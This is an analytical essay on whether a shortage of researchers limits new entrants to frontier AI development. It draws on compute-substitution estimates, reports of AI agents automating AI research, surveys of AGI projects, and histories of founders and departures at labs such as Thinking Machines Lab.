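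The estimates conflict because calculations became much cheaper while the largest models grew enormously. If the price of a calculation halves but a realistic experiment needs ten times as many, the experiment costs five times as much. Measured in calculations, compute became cheaper relative to wages and the companies bought far more of it, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But the cost of experiments at the scale of the latest models rose faster than wages, and the companies kept paying for them, as they would if researchers could not manage without them.

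The data cannot settle which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

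The higher estimate isn't robust either. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one seems qualitatively different.

We could learn little about elite researchers even from a precise value of *σ*, because the formula treats all labour as equally good. The formula also describes companies at or near the frontier. A company trying to match last year's model needs smaller experiments than the leader does, so the more optimistic estimate may suit it better, though nobody has measured this. Whether people or compute set the tighter limit is still an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that a lack of compute for experiments holds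 back progress, but leaves that possibility out of its own model.

### Whether AI systems ease the shortage

The supply of research labour may no longer depend only on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system consists of coding agents, AI models that write and run programs over many steps.

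By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A person can set four agents to work and throw away what three of them produce.

People still choose the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. They also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

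OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If an agent can answer such questions, a newcomer may depend less on the tacit knowledge of experienced colleagues. But OpenAI's agents work on its own systems, presumably with access to its code and records, and a newcomer would have to build up both.

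Eleven days later Anthropic released its R&D Automation Index, which rates AI research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at AL3, where AI may do large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

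Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders have limited means of checking the figures. Both companies also sell the agents they are describing. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Using work records instead is probably an improvement, but someone still has to judge who led a task.

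### A test with outside judges

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what agents can do alone. The team took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude and further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6.

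The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and humans helped mostly with logistics. The agents also thought of approaches much like the authors' first ideas, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

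Twelve of the project's collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred answers to the same questions. The comparison also disadvantaged the agents, because the human authors had spent months on the problems and nobody tested what a good graduate student could do in six days. But both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of money did not limit their thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat of one test. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

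The agents' strengths suit a follower better than a leader. A follower already knows the target, so it can give an agent a clear task and a score to improve. In the CORE-Bench test, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Rerunning someone's code is much easier than rebuilding GPT-3 from a description, but it is a large part of how researchers catch up with a field.

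### Who gets the cheaper labour

The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If anyone can rent the agents that make this possible, hiring becomes a much smaller obstacle for newcomers. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices. Ten people working 230 days a year at that rate would spend about $1.4 million, which a start-up could afford. They would spend about $16 million at the $7,000 a day of OpenAI's heavier users.

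But agents run on chips, so replacing people with agents turns part of a talent shortage into a compute shortage. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model. For a future AI that could fully replace a human researcher, total research labour is

L = H + (A × K_inf) ÷ c

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K_inf* is the compute available for running AI researchers, and *c* is the amount that one of them needs. A company with few people can make up the numbers if it has enough chips, but so can its larger rivals.

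More labour also helps less if something else is the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of it. If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents do it ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times faster, the same figure as in the last row of the table above, where extra labour has to wait for compute.

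OpenAI appears to have more experiments waiting than chips to run them. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the training work it analysed, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers reassigned about 85 per cent of the freed chips to other models. A newcomer with excellent agents would need chips for its experiments as well as for the agents.

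Cheaper research labour could also make entry harder if the leaders keep the best systems to themselves. Suppose a leader has 1,000 researchers, a newcomer has 10, and AI agents can do the work of another 1,000. Without the agents, the leader has a 100-to-1 advantage in labour. That shrinks to about 2 to 1 if both companies can use the agents, but grows to 200 to 1 if only the leader can. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that with AI helping to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

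Withholding the best agents for a few months could be enough to hold a newcomer back. Anthropic reports that the share of work led by Claude rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent six months later. If those figures are even roughly right, a newcomer that always had to use agents four or five months old would miss much of the benefit.

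## How many projects entered and who founded them

People who believed that talent was scarce expected few serious AGI projects. Counting the projects is a way to check this, but the result depends heavily on what qualifies. For 2020 alone, defensible counts range from two to seventy-two.

### Seventy-two projects, most of them tiny

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45, which he called a lower bound because he used only published information. Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72.

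A project qualified if it described itself as an AGI project or was trying to build something that people would regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It counted as active if it had published anything, even a blog post, in the previous three years. A project that closed in 2019 still counted for 2020. Groups that worked only on deep learning had to state explicitly that they wanted to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually.

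With hindsight, the deep-learning rule left out some of the most important work. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not list Google Brain because they judged that it focused on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, although Google's researchers had designed the transformer three years earlier.

Most of the projects that qualified were very small. Thirty of the 72 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 had between five and fifteen. Some were one person's hobby. Only four had 50 or more people. Two were Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain, and the other two, DeepMind and OpenAI, were clearly serious projects. The research groups at Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent were also on the list, and could have become serious projects if their parent companies had chosen to spend the money.

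The count rose from 45 to 72 mostly because the search methods improved. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 24 already existed in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 26 of the 39 by methods Baum had not used, mainly by searching Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They revised the 2017 figure to at least 70, so the total had hardly changed in three years.

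Twelve of the original 45 projects, or 27 per cent, were inactive by 2020. The revised figures, with 57 of 70 projects still active, overstate the survival rate. Fitzgerald and colleagues added 25 projects to the 2017 list, and could find them partly because all but one were still running in 2020.

They also found 39 organisations that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, and left them out of the count. They suspected that some used the term to attract attention.

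### Twelve developers, or five, or two

Epoch AI measures entry by the computing power used to train a model, which excludes hobby projects. Its lower threshold is 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts two models above this level in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with another 94 probably above it. DeepMind made the first two, both of which played the board game Go. The number of developers is smaller than the number of models because one company can release several in a year.

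The higher threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose a "systemic risk". In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above this threshold. They came from twelve organisations, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The table below uses the largest estimate for each developer.

| Minimum training compute (operations) | Developers | Which ones |
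|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 12 | the eight below, plus Nvidia, Huawei, Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 | the five below, plus Zhipu, ByteDance and Mistral |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | Anthropic and xAI |

The bottom half of the table is uncertain. Anthropic's place in the last row depends on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative, and Meta's place in the third row depends on a model that was still in training. Epoch AI gives no figure for several OpenAI and Google models, some of which may belong in the last row. It also lists 22 other models that it thinks fell short of 10²⁵, though it cannot rule out that they reached it.

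A compute threshold also measures spending better than ability, so it can leave out a newcomer that trains a good model cheaply and include a company that spends heavily on a mediocre one. DeepSeek is missing from the table because the published details of its V3 model imply only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the minimum. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B also fell short, with 7.9 × 10²⁴.

By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the leading developers. The best models from at least five others (Meta, xAI, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek) trailed by some months. In total, probably over twenty developers still train large general models from scratch, since one recruiter puts the number in China alone at about a dozen. Anyone who expected three or four leading projects was about right. Musk, who thought in 2018 that there might soon be only Google, was wrong, and so was anyone who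 expected nobody else to get close to the leaders.

### Where the founders came from

Only three of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list had a project in the 2020 survey: OpenAI, Google (through DeepMind) and Meta (through a small project at Facebook). Five more already existed but were not in the survey. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco were large companies with plenty of money and engineers, and Zhipu was a young company from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

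The remaining four, Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and xAI, were founded later, and researchers from the leading laboratories helped start all of them. Anthropic's founders included the GPT-3 paper's lead author and the first two authors on OpenAI's scaling-laws paper. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, started Inflection with another DeepMind researcher and the investor Reid Hoffman. One of Mistral's three founders had worked on DeepMind's Chinchilla, and the other two had worked on Meta's Llama models. Musk recruited eleven researchers to start xAI, mostly from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

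Verdict, a business technology magazine, describes several later companies with similar origins. The next table adds two Chinese developers and a new American start-up for comparison.

| Company | Founded | Where the main founders had worked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | reached the frontier |
| Inflection | 2022 | DeepMind | passed 10²⁵, then lost most of its staff to Microsoft |
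| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | passed 10²⁵ but remained behind the leaders |
| xAI | 2023 | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft | came close to the frontier |
| H Company | 2023 | DeepMind | lost three of its five co-founders |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | no product by early 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI, Meta | released models well behind the leaders |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | a Chinese hedge fund | within months of the frontier |
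| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Chinese and American universities, with spells at Google and Facebook | within months of the frontier |
| Flapping Airplanes | 2026 | Stanford, Neuralink | no product by October 2026 |

Among the spin-outs, only Anthropic clearly reached the frontier, and xAI came close. Both had very strong founding teams, but most of the others did too, so a strong team was evidently not enough. It is harder to judge whether one was necessary. No company founded since 2020 without such a team has led the field, although DeepSeek and Moonshot AI got within months of the leaders.

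The concentration of researchers at a few companies seems to have helped create these rivals. In the decade after Google bought DeepMind, its staff gained experience on machines that no university could afford and met colleagues they could later start companies with. Former DeepMind staff helped found at least four of the companies in the table, and OpenAI alumni helped found at least four. Because researchers could move, their concentration in 2014 didn't mean that outsiders could never assemble a team.

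Investors chose which founders to fund, so the founders' backgrounds are weaker evidence than they seem that building a leading model requires scarce talent. If investors believe that only people from OpenAI or DeepMind can build one, they will give their billions to those people, and nearly every well-funded laboratory will have such founders, even if others could have done as well with the same money.

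Flapping Airplanes is a useful test of whether scarce research talent keeps new projects out. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the founders are Ben and Asher Spector, brothers who were graduate students in computer science and statistics at Stanford, and Aidan Smith, who had worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink while in college. They want to train models on far less data. The company raised $180 million at launch and $1 billion nine months later.

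*A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the lab had nothing to sell. If it had 24 employees, investors valued it at about $250 million per person. Thinking Machines, with a founding team of 42 and a $12 billion valuation in 2025, was valued at about $290 million per person. Investors therefore paid nearly as much per person for the lab's clever outsiders as for the former OpenAI leaders at Thinking Machines, though in a more excited market. The lab has yet to show that it can train a competitive model.

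### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and took about 20 of her former colleagues with her. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding members, was chief scientist, and Barret Zoph became chief technology officer. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors that included the rival chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Verdict attributes the investment to the founding team, which seems right because the company had not yet released a product.

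The company's first product, Tinker, appeared in October 2025. It helps customers adapt an existing language model to a particular job, which is useful but far from AGI. That same month Andrew Tulloch, one of the six co-founders, left for Meta, which had tried to buy the company.

The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that in January 2026 Murati told a staff meeting she had dismissed Zoph, and that two researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message before the meeting ended. Five people left that week, four of them for OpenAI. Sharma's *OpenAI Draws Founders Back as Murati Lab Struggles to Hold Talent* quotes an OpenAI executive saying that hiring Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had "been in the works for several weeks".

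More people left in the spring. The Next Web (2026) reports that Devendra Chaplot went to xAI in March. Joshua Gross, who had helped build Tinker, went to Meta. *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish report from Realtid, cites Business Insider figures showing that 13 of the 42 people in the original team had left by May, including three of the six co-founders. The American Bazaar reports that seven members of the founding team went to Meta. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Weng, a fourth co-founder, returned to OpenAI in July after months of illness. Murati and Schulman were then the only co-founders still at the company.

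Pay explains only part of this. Many of the early staff had just completed a year, when employees of American technology companies usually receive their first shares. Anyone who leaves before then gives up all their shares, and Realtid notes that several departures came soon after that date. Zoph's dismissal looks more like a falling-out than a bidding war, and Weng's reasons were personal. Metz also left OpenAI after about seven months, and had moved to Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

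Thinking Machines survived all this, growing from about 40 people to more than 150 in a year, and still attracted well-known researchers. Soumith Chintala, who created PyTorch, came from Meta and replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* also mentions Neal Wu, who won three gold medals at a programming Olympiad.

The enlarged team trained its own models too. In November 2026 the company announced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them at a time. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that, by the company's own account, the model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That score was far above those of the company's earlier models but still far below the leading ones. Losing four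 co-founders did not stop the company from entering the field. The loss may have limited its progress, but the company was less than two years old and might have been behind anyway.

Investors do not seem to have been put off for long. In January, Thinking Machines Lab was seeking a valuation of $50 billion and its backers were uneasy. By September it was in talks to raise money at a $40 billion valuation, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, gives the expected amount as $5 billion to $6 billion. In November the company was close to raising $5 billion at that valuation, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider report.

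If the deal goes through, the company will have more than tripled in value while losing most of its co-founders. By then, investors may have cared more about its models and new staff, or they may have been paying more for AI companies in general. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled in nine months without any comparable change in its team.

The company's history also shows a weakness in the simple formula for how many projects a pool of researchers can support. The formula always allows more projects when a larger share of researchers is free to move. Murati could start her company because 20 people were free to leave OpenAI, but her recruits were just as free to leave her. Because high mobility also makes a project harder to keep together, it may raise the number of new laboratories much more than the number that last.

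### Money, machines and ChatGPT

The supply of researchers may have had little to do with the number of entrants. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it quickly gained a huge audience. That gave investors a reason to fund large models and established companies a reason to build them.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. Many of the companies in the table date from 2023 or later, but Anthropic and Inflection were already operating before ChatGPT. On Epoch AI's lower threshold, the total number of large models rose more than sixfold between 2020 and 2022, from five to 32, and then about fourfold over the next two years. Percentage growth was therefore faster before ChatGPT, although far more models appeared afterwards (95, compared with 27). Epoch AI attributes the spread of large models to growing investment and cheaper hardware, and both trends began before 2022.

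Mistral and xAI both started in 2023 with researchers from the leading laboratories, but Elon Musk could raise far more money for xAI than Mistral's three founders could raise in Paris. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's largest training run used about 22 times as much compute as Mistral's, and xAI got closer to the frontier. This is only a rough test of the effect of money, because xAI also had more founders and they had different skills, but talent is unlikely to account for most of a 22-fold difference in compute.

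Staying near the front also costs more each year. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If one run costs $300 million today, an equally ambitious one will cost about $1.7 billion in two years, which is nearly all of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines first raised. A team that was good enough to enter in 2025 could drop out in 2027 only because it failed to raise more money.

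Chip sellers have an interest in preventing that. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines in 2025 and was expected to supply about half of the new money, and it is also a reported backer of Flapping Airplanes. Such companies spend much of their money on Nvidia's chips, so some of the investment presumably comes back as sales. More laboratories also mean more customers, and Nvidia probably does not want to depend on three or four large companies that are designing their own chips.

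Money alone does not lead companies to enter either. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched seven rich technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI project at any of them in 2020. Amazon and Alibaba have since trained large general models. Both could have afforded to do this earlier, and neither had to wait for a particular group of researchers to become available, so the most likely change was in how much their managers thought such models were worth. Cottier thought the same lack of conviction had held back Google and DeepMind before GPT-3.

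Capital therefore explains the entry of large companies better than talent does. For start-ups the two are hard to separate, because Murati and Sutskever raised their money on their reputations. An unknown engineer with the same plan would not have got that money, whatever their ability. Verdict reports that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, was valued at $32 billion by April 2025, less than a year after he founded it, without having released anything.

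### Projects that lost their people

The clearest cases of projects failing for lack of people are small academic ones in Baum's surveys. The number of AGI projects at universities fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020, mainly because their leaders retired or moved on to other work. A project at Singapore's defence research agency became inactive when its leader left. These groups depended so heavily on one person that nobody continued the work. This is fairly common in academic research and has little to do with a global shortage of researchers.

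Inflection is the best-known case of a well-funded company dropping out. It had raised $1.3 billion and trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff in March 2024. Inflection stayed in business but stopped competing to build leading models. Its finances may explain this better than a shortage of talent, since the staff left a company with few paying customers and growing training bills for one that could pay those bills.

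Adept, which former OpenAI and Google researchers founded in 2022, lost staff in the same way three months later, when Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team. Adept said it would have had to spend a lot of its time raising money to keep building general models. In both cases, the lack of capital or customers probably came before the loss of staff.

Losing founders is not always a sign of a talent shortage. Three of the five founders of H Company, a French start-up, left soon after it raised $220 million, citing "operational differences". Verdict reports a suspicion that investors had too much control. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in June 2025, after Meta had tried and failed to buy the company. Safe Superintelligence continued under Sutskever.

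Apple may be the strongest candidate for a rich company that fell short because it lacked the right people. In 2025 the head of its foundation-model team left for Meta, and several colleagues followed. In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini models in its Siri assistant. However, Apple had also spent much less on AI data centres than its rivals, so a lack of compute or interest could explain the outcome equally well.

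None of these cases involves a well-funded laboratory that closed because it could not find anyone able to do the work. This is weaker evidence against a talent barrier than it seems, because a laboratory usually has to recruit a team before it can raise much money. Would-be founders who could not recruit a team would not appear in Baum's surveys or on Epoch AI's list.
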